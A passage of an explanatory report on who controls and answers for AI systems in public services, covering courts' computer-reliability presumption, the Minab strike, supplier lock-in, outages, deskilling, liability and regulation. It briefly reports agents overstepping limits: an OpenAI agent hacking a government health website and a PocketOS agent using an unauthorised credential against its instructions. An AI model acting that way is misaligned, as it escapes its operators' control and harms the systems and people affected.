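The justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption that computers are reliable could create an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. According to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, she objected that the amendment would also cover text messages, emails and medical records, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a better case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's output. By the next debate, in March, the presumption was still law, and the government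 was proposing to act through rules of court procedure. One peer complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, and another called it a quick fix.

Levitt's objection that the amendment is too broad is reasonable, since few trials depend on whether a phone displayed a text message correctly. Restoring section 69 might also have helped subpostmasters less than its supporters hope. Fujitsu's employees vouched for Horizon in court even after the repeal, and they could have done the same under the old law. A defendant would gain more from a right to the system's logs and its list of known faults. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it.

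American judges are considering a different approach. A proposed federal rule (U.S. Courts, 2025) would cover machine output that is offered without an expert witness and would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Courts could admit such output only if it met the reliability standard for human experts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt, which avoids much of the difficulty that worried the British minister.

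### The school in Minab

The subpostmasters eventually obtained enough records to prove what had gone wrong, but the public still has to rely on leaks about a missile strike on a school in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and several reports say more than 120 children were killed. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure on it to publish in July. It had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

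Most of what has been reported about the cause comes from unnamed officials. People involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that they blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system that Palantir supplies to the military, had recommended the school as a target. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than Bloomberg's evidence allows, because the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion.

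President Trump, however, publicly blamed Iran. In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Outlook India reported that month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the investigation.

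Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. The military holds the full record, if one exists, and Amodei's answer leaves open whether Claude was involved. But his answer does show that a supplier can be unable to say what its own model did once a customer has built it into a larger system.

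Even if Petraeus is right and a human made the final decision, investigators would still need to know what that person saw on the screen, how old the images were, how long the person had to look, and whether anything indicated that the building was a school. The US command in the region has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Without the findings, outsiders cannot judge whether these changes address what went wrong.

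### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

A defender of automation can object that this holds software to a standard that people don't meet. People also give reasons that have little to do with the causes of their choices, and a caseworker who rejects a claim may be wrong about why. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

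The objection is right about causes, but it has less force against the demand for a justification. The law requires officials to state which facts they found and which rule they applied, both of which others can check. It has never required them to explain their own psychology. An office that uses software can also state the facts and the rule. A language model's written reasoning can serve as a draft of that statement, as long as a person checks it against the wage records and nobody presents it as a description of how the model works.

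People also make better witnesses, because a tribunal can question a caseworker, follow up an evasive answer and punish a lie. A model asked why it acted will produce more text, but that text is a new output, subject to the same doubts as the reasoning it wrote at the time. A fault in the model also affects everyone it assesses, whereas a caseworker's unexplained habit affects only that caseworker's files.

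Automated decisions are easier to test by experiment than human ones. Staff can run the same case through a model hundreds of times, changing one fact at a time, but a caseworker can't forget a file and decide it afresh. An office that has kept the inputs and can still run the old version may therefore learn more about a wrong flag than it could have learned about a caseworker's hunch. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the office has only its own records to consult.

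## Keeping alternatives: suppliers, staff skills and the ability to leave

An organisation may have records proving that a model is wrong and still have no choice but to keep using it. Suppose the benefits office learns that its model counts some wages twice, and the supplier says a fix will take six months. If caseworkers can check wage records by hand, or another supplier can take over, the head of benefits can refuse to act on the model's flags until it is fixed. Otherwise the head can complain, but will probably accept the flags because the alternative is to check nobody.

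An organisation that cannot work without a system cannot credibly reject its results. Retained option value, the worth of the alternatives that remain feasible after adoption, therefore affects every other form of control. A supplier also has less reason to make corrections quickly if it knows the customer cannot leave.

Whether the office can do without its software depends on what the software does. The model only looks for overpayments. If the office switched it off for a month, every claimant would still get paid, and the office would postpone collecting €108,000, or €100 from each of the 1,080 people who really owe money. It could afford that. If the same product also calculated and sent all 20,000 monthly payments, switching it off would leave people without rent money, and the supplier would know that any threat to do so was a bluff. If the office bought the two functions as separate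 systems from the start, it could switch off the model without stopping payments.

### Prices, data and people

An organisation can depend on a supplier's model and prices, and on the data and working methods it has built around that model. It can also depend on the model because its staff no longer know how to do the work themselves.

A supplier can raise its prices, change how its model behaves or retire it. A rough formula gives the most it can overcharge before a customer would gain by leaving:

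**highest extra price per month = cost of leaving ÷ months over which the customer would benefit**

If switching suppliers would cost the benefits office €60,000 and the office plans three years ahead, its current supplier can charge about €1,670 a month more than an equally good rival. Cutting the switching cost to €15,000 would reduce that to about €420. This calculation ignores the risk that the switch goes badly, which lets the supplier charge even more.

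Much of the difficulty of leaving a supplier comes from what customers build for themselves. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation histories, connections to other applications, access rules, prompt collections, and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) mentions embeddings, the numerical codes a model uses to represent text. Another supplier's model generally can't use these embeddings, so the customer has to process all its documents again.

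Changing suppliers doesn't end an organisation's dependence on software if its staff can no longer do the work without it. The office could own its model and hold every record, yet be unable to switch the model off because the last caseworker who could work out an overpayment from payslips has retired.

### What leaving a supplier takes

To replace its agent, the benefits office would have to rewrite the interfaces the agent uses to read wage records and stop payments. It would also have to move its data, including the notes and logs on the old supplier's servers. If the old supplier had tuned a model on the office's past cases, the office would have to tune the new one on the same cases, which it could do only if it had kept them. Then it would have to test the new system and teach caseworkers how it tends to fail, because they would have learned to spot the old system's mistakes.

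Verint, which makes software for call centres, had to replace Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as the model approached retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose a successor for a service that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. Verint faces such a change roughly every 12 months and has more than a dozen products that use language models.

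Eleven models passed the company's checks on cost, privacy, licensing and bias. The team immediately rejected two because they couldn't reliably produce the output format that Verint's software requires. It dropped three more because tests didn't show they were more accurate than the old model, and another because it was slow. Automated grading saved time, but on the company's own questions the best automatic grader passed about 38% of the answers that human assessors had marked wrong. The team estimated this error rate from a small sample and allowed for it when comparing models.

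The main replacement was cheaper and faster, and it gave more correct answers, by an estimated 10 percentage points on Verint's questions and 6 on a public set. The old prompt still worked well, and rewriting it in three ways for one of the new models brought no clear improvement. A forced move can therefore leave a customer better off. But Verint changed only the model, kept its own data and product, and already had test questions. The benefits office could build a similar test set from its monthly checks of 100 flags. After six months, it would have 600 cases with known answers for testing a rival's model.

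IBM's survey *Do you control your AI—or just think you do?* reports that 93% of executives say sovereignty shapes their AI strategy, but only 18% keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI systems, and 71% would find it difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model. IBM gives no sample size with these figures, and it sells services to companies worried about AI sovereignty. If the inventory figure is roughly right, it is the most worrying of the three, because an organisation can't plan to leave a system it doesn't know it has.

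Figures on what companies do in practice are scarce. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites research in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Lock-in could explain this, but so could customer satisfaction. The paper also reports that companies tend to add suppliers rather than replace existing ones. Some do leave if the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

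### An outage and a government order

A customer may also have to manage without a supplier without warning. At 06:04 UTC on 2 June 2026, Anthropic began investigating errors across several Claude models. The errors affected services including the chat website, Claude Code and the interface that customers' own software uses (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across multiple models*, 2026). Pingoru, a site that tracks outages, puts the end of the incident at 11:49, almost six hours later (*Elevated errors on multiple models*, 2026). Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, warns that such an outage stops customer-support bots and data processing, but does not name a company where this happened.

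VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* reports another disruption to Claude on 5 June. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) reports that Claude's chat website failed for 45 minutes on 18 June.

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis of American users' complaints by the measurement company Ookla. Ookla counted the days on which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. It found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. However, Ookla defined "usual" as each service's median over the whole period, so a service that gained users quickly would show more such days towards the end even if it failed no more often.

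An outage at an AI supplier does less damage to a customer that uses AI to write software than to one whose software needs AI while it runs. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 709 outages at 17 AI suppliers, includes a study of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. During OpenAI's outages, traders created about a third fewer new trading programs. Programs that were already running were unaffected by outages at any of the suppliers. The benefits office could likewise keep its predictive model working through an outage by running it on its own computers, but its agent needs a language model for every case.

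Ten days after the June outage, Anthropic's customers lost two models for almost three weeks. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It understood that the government was worried about a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic considered minor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that Anthropic did not try to separate customers by nationality, so even purely American firms lost access.

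The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Customers could not have sped this up, because the dispute was between the supplier and its government.

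Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* recounts that Dan Shipper's team, which had relied on Fable 5 for nearly all its coding, switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, within hours. The team apparently improvised its resilience, although Thoughtworks concludes that nobody could do so at that moment. It helped that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so the team had had little time to build anything around it. Programmers can also test code the same way whichever model wrote it. A benefits office whose agent had been connected to its payment system for two years could not expect to switch so quickly.

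### Switching rights and exit plans in European law

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. This right probably covers most AI models sold as online services. A contract may require no more than two months' notice. The provider must then help the customer move, normally within 30 days, and keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months but must justify the delay. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than the switch costs it, and after that it may not charge for switching. It can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

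These rules protect a customer's data better than they protect its working system. The benefits office could take its wage records and the model's flags with it. But the provider may withhold its trade secrets and intellectual property, which might include a model it had tuned on the office's cases. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as storage and computing power, have to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. The Act is also written for customers who choose to leave, so it would not have kept Fable 5 running.

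The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It requires them to have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must allow for the supplier's collapse, a decline in quality or the end of the contract. It must also identify alternatives and set out how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier, or back in-house, without disrupting its business. The firm must test the plan "sufficiently" and review it periodically. Its contract must oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

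DORA doesn't apply to a benefits office, but the office could write the same kind of plan. The transition period is the weakest part of the plan, because a contract can't make a supplier disobey its government. Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June, the day it received the order, so a bank that relied on them needed an alternative that already worked.

### What happens to skills that people stop using

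An exit plan that returns work to staff assumes that they can still do it. "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, explains why they may not be able to. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. When the machine fails, an operator who is out of practice has to handle an unusual problem that demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely get to practise.

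The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths, then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

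The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With the AI switched on, the share was 25.3%, no better than before the doctors had it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had lost so much skill in three months. The clinics were also seeing more patients from their waiting lists, using capacity freed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Margondai, Rader and colleagues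 (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced ones did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they used the AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. For the six experienced doctors, the figure fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

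The studies measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their AI-free days resembled an outage. The Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, like staff whose organisation has left its supplier. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI has gone. If they are right, people are least prepared to work without AI when a system fails suddenly.

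*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) hints at the opposite effect in beginners. It reported better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but included only six doctors.

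Experiments outside medicine have also produced conflicting results on whether using AI makes people worse at working without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions. Once the researchers took the AI away, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for those who never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm in a randomised experiment, and people kept some of the gains from using AI when they worked without it.

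What people do while the AI is helping them may explain part of the difference. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that people who did more of their own reasoning on logic puzzles improved more. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, especially if they had used the help passively. These experiments were short, so they are better evidence of how people learn than of whether a caseworker with twenty years' experience forgets how to do the job.

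Aviation has a longer history of automation, which, according to Margondai and colleagues, leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If benefits work is similar, caseworkers would remember how to enter a payment long after they could no longer tell which of two wage records is wrong.

People may also avoid work they can still do. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go four working days without language models. Some postponed tasks until the study ended, or accepted lower standards, and one called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Participants also reported understanding their work better.

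Losing access mattered less when the tools were new. Italy blocked ChatGPT in April 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study that found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output. But *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that the ban was short and that some developers may have evaded it. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, so few people could have come to depend on it.

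### Is dependence just specialisation?

Every organisation depends on specialists, and full self-reliance would be wasteful. A city that trained its own language model to avoid needing a supplier would spend money that could have gone to claimants, and would probably end up with a worse model. Some skills are not worth keeping. Few accountants can add a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors could, and their clients are no worse off. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills.

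This is a good argument against self-reliance, but it doesn't show that an organisation can do without alternatives. A hospital buys its electricity from the grid but still keeps a generator for its operating theatres. The generator doesn't need to power the car park as well. Similarly, the benefits office can keep a fallback for paying claimants, which can't wait, and go without one for finding overpayments.

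The comparison with calculators also has limits, because calculators are cheap and interchangeable, and no manufacturer can switch them all off at once. Overpayment decisions, unlike a calculator's arithmetic, are also open to appeal, and a caseworker who can't work out an overpayment from payslips can't judge an appeal properly. The office therefore needs that skill even while its software is working.

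### A second supplier, an in-house model or regular practice

| Remedy | What it costs | What it helps with | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Another set of connections and tests to maintain | One supplier's outage, price rise or withdrawal | Failures that affect both suppliers, and lost skills |
| A model run in-house | Equipment, engineers and possibly weaker results | Withdrawn access, price rises and forced upgrades | Breakdowns of the organisation's own equipment, and lost skills |
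| Regular practice without the system | Staff time and slower work | Lost skills, and short interruptions from any cause | More work than people can do by hand |

A second supplier is useful only if the organisation keeps testing both models, because the same prompt can produce different results in each. Thoughtworks considers this worthwhile in some cases but warns that it adds complexity. It suggests a simpler option, which is to use another company that hosts the same model. A second host might help in an outage like that of 2 June, but it would not help if a government ordered the model itself to be withdrawn.

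Two suppliers can also fail together. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies identified no common cause. The timing may have been a coincidence, or the three services may share a dependency that nobody has identified.

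Running a model in-house removes the supplier's power to withdraw it, but the organisation then has to keep it working. Verint ruled out several candidate models partly because dedicated hosting outside the United States would have cost too much. A company faces a related choice when it decides whether to use AI to write its own software or buy a finished product. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that writing the software replaces dependence on one application with dependence on computing power and models, which is easier to escape because several providers offer much the same thing. The argument is plausible as long as the company employs people who understand the software.

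Practice is the only one of these remedies that preserves skills. Caseworkers at the benefits office could get much of it during the monthly checks of random flags by calculating each claimant's entitlement from payslips before they see the model's figure. The office would also use these checks to measure the model's error rate.

Even with practice, staff can't check cases as fast as the model. Checking all 20,000 by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 44 full-time staff. The 2.7 full-time staff needed to review the model's flags could check only 1,200 cases, or 6%, and would have to choose them by a simple rule, such as a large gap between reported and recorded wages. They would miss many overpayments, but the office could work this way for months during a dispute with its supplier.

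The office could reasonably use a different remedy for each part of its system. A predictive model of this kind is usually small enough to run on an ordinary server, so the office could insist on holding its own copy. For the agent, it could keep a second language model tested and ready, and have staff write the letters if both failed. The payments should not depend on either model.

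## Who answers for the system, and how to test that control is real

A benefits office that has a backup language model and caseworkers who can calculate overpayments by hand still needs somebody to decide when to use them. If the agent takes money from the wrong people, somebody also has to answer to those people and put things right. One well-known philosophical argument concludes that nobody is to blame when some machines make such a mistake.

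### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that go on learning while people use them. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for an event only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee a particular act of a learning system, because its behaviour depends on what it has picked up from data and experience.
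3. Nobody is therefore to blame for that act.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

The second premise is plausible for a single act but not for a pattern of acts. Nobody at the benefits office can say which of this month's 1,200 flags are wrong, but anyone who has tested the model knows that about 120 will be. The office still chose to withhold money from all 1,200 people. People also chose the agent's instructions, the systems it can reach and the limits on what it may do there. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they couldn't foresee which child it would bite.

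This reply doesn't cover harm that no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for such harm, but somebody can still have a duty to explain what happened, pay for the damage and prevent a repeat. The law often separates these duties from blame. For example, a manufacturer may have to compensate a person injured by a defective product even if it took care in making it.

Responsibility can also get lost when too many people share it. A supplier trained the benefits model, an engineer connected the agent to the payment system, a manager approved the cut-off and a caseworker clicked "confirm". Each can truthfully say that their part would have done no harm without the others. Several people are partly responsible, but in practice it is hard to get any of them to act. It helps to decide, before anything goes wrong, who must answer for the system.

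### A chatbot's promise

A small Canadian case shows how a tribunal can assign responsibility without deciding whether a machine can be at fault. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he looked for flights on Air Canada's website. A chatbot on the site told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

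In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

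The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action such as withholding money. It also contrasts with the Pintarich case, where an Australian taxpayer bore the cost of relying on a computer-generated letter. The outcomes differed partly because an Australian statute required an official to reach a decision before cancelling interest, while Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care in what it told them.

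Moffatt could prove his case because he had kept a screenshot of the conversation. When he sent it to the airline in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada was therefore more willing to correct its software than to pay the customer it had misled. In Robodebt, officials did the opposite, cancelling individual debts but keeping the rule.

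### The hammer and the hacker

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes a similar view of AI agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, the interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. He said that in many cases where AI companies had announced that an agent broke loose, the audit trails showed that somebody had told it to do what it did.

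No rule, statute or court ruling backs his remarks, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, but they indicate how the agency may use its existing powers. Five days later, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the FTC was investigating the industry for dangers to consumers.

The hammer is a poor comparison for some agents, because they can look for another tool when the first one fails. The agent at PocketOS found a credential that nobody had told it to use and broke its written instructions. Ferguson's conclusion still holds, but his reason for it needs to be broader. People are responsible for what they made possible as well as for what they asked for, and somebody had left that credential where the agent could reach it.

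Ferguson doesn't hold suppliers responsible for everything their customers do. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service whose users could generate fake product reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC reasoned that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use the tool to break the law. But Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, which had misled customers about what its AI could do. Under this approach, a supplier answers for its own claims and for misuse it has reason to expect.

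American criminal law leaves a gap closer to the one Matthias described. The main federal hacking statute applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm testified to the Senate that such laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. If an engineer asks an agent to test one system and it breaks into another, the engineer may not have intended the break-in, and the agent isn't a person. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, adds that it is uncertain whether the company that built the model or the business that used it would be at fault.

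Two proposals in Congress would narrow the gap. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill also covers those who operate agents and includes both criminal and civil liability. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's draft addresses Matthias's gap more directly, because a developer would have to pay whether or not it could have foreseen what the agent did, but it would also give careful developers less credit.

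### Supplier, deployer and user

Brinsa divides control over an agent among three parties, and gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint. The employee wants only a draft reply, but the employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the wrong person, the employee's request alone doesn't explain the leak, which also depended on the employer's and developer's decisions.

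At the benefits office, the parties could divide their responsibilities like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model's training, its default behaviour and updates | Known faults, false claims and changes made without warning |
| Deployer (the office) | The cut-off, the agent's access and the limits on deductions | Every decision the office makes about a claimant |
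| User (a caseworker) | The request, and approval where the office requires it | What they asked for or approved, given the time and information they had |

The office should answer to the claimant even if the supplier caused the fault. A claimant has no contract with the supplier and usually can't tell a faulty model from a badly chosen cut-off. The office can recover its costs from the supplier if their contract allows it. That contract should also specify who must fix a fault and how soon.

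Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer takes on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use. An office that adapted an ordinary chatbot to decide who must repay benefits could become responsible for the resulting system's design.

Within the office, different people should control the agent's written instructions and its technical permissions. An instruction works only if the model follows it, while another system enforces a permission whatever the model does. According to Brinsa, the agent's instructions at PocketOS prohibited an action that its token allowed, and the action went through.

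Suppose the benefits agent's instructions forbid deductions of more than €100, and the agent fails to follow them in one case out of a thousand. At 1,200 deductions a month, it would exceed the limit about 14 times a year. If the payment system also rejects any deduction over €100, none of these would go through. But the payment system can't detect when an employer has reported the same wages twice, so the agent still needs an instruction to check for that.

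The head of benefits, who knows the work, can approve the agent's instructions and decide which actions it may take. A separate security team can issue the agent's credentials, confirm that they allow only those actions, and withdraw them if necessary. If one engineer controls both the instructions and the credentials, a single mistake or hurried request can change what the agent is told and what it can do, with nobody else to notice. The agent should also have its own credentials. If it uses a caseworker's login, any deduction the agent makes will be logged as the caseworker's.

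### What current rules require

The AI Act sets detailed duties for deployers, but most of those for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions and appoint competent overseers. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires them to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must include what they will do if those risks materialise and how people can complain.

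These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including decisions on public benefits, will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

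The delay was partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time, and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Claimants may have the opposite complaint, since a benefits office like the invented one would produce another 1,920 wrong flags during the 16-month delay. The GDPR's right to contest some automated decisions applies in the meantime.

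Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already binds most federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The levels depend partly on whether anyone can undo the effects:

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
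|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | Software |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person |

The directive also requires departments to explain their decisions and tell people how to challenge them. It applies only to the government's own departments, not to companies or a city's benefits office. Its main weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire itself. A deduction looks like level II if the office repays it within a week, but like level III if it leads to an eviction. A department that wants to make decisions without human involvement has a reason to assume the first outcome.

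Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers limiting an agent's risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place and helping users act responsibly. The framework treats whether an agent's actions can be reversed as one factor in its risk, and recommends checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible steps. Among these frameworks, it deals most directly with the gap between what an agent is instructed to do and what its access allows it to do.

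The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends giving people ways to appeal against results, and making clear who is responsible for overriding or switching off a system that isn't working as intended. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including internal audits and corrective action. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate covers the management system, so an office could hold one even if 10% of its flags were wrong.

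Leading American AI developers signed a separate set of commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, and in December the White House announced deadlines for carrying them out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary, although Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to be able to enforce them. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

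| Framework | Binding? | Contestation | Reversal | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployer duties | Yes, from December 2027 for benefits systems | Notice and explanation, but no general right to have a decision changed | Overseers can override or stop the system | Logs for at least six months |
| Canada's directive | Yes, for most federal departments | Information on how to challenge a decision | A person decides where effects are hard to reverse | Explanations and records of decisions |
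| Singapore's framework | No | Little | Approval before irreversible actions | Monitoring and traceable agents |
| NIST's framework | No | Appeals and feedback | Override, shutdown and recovery | Documentation |
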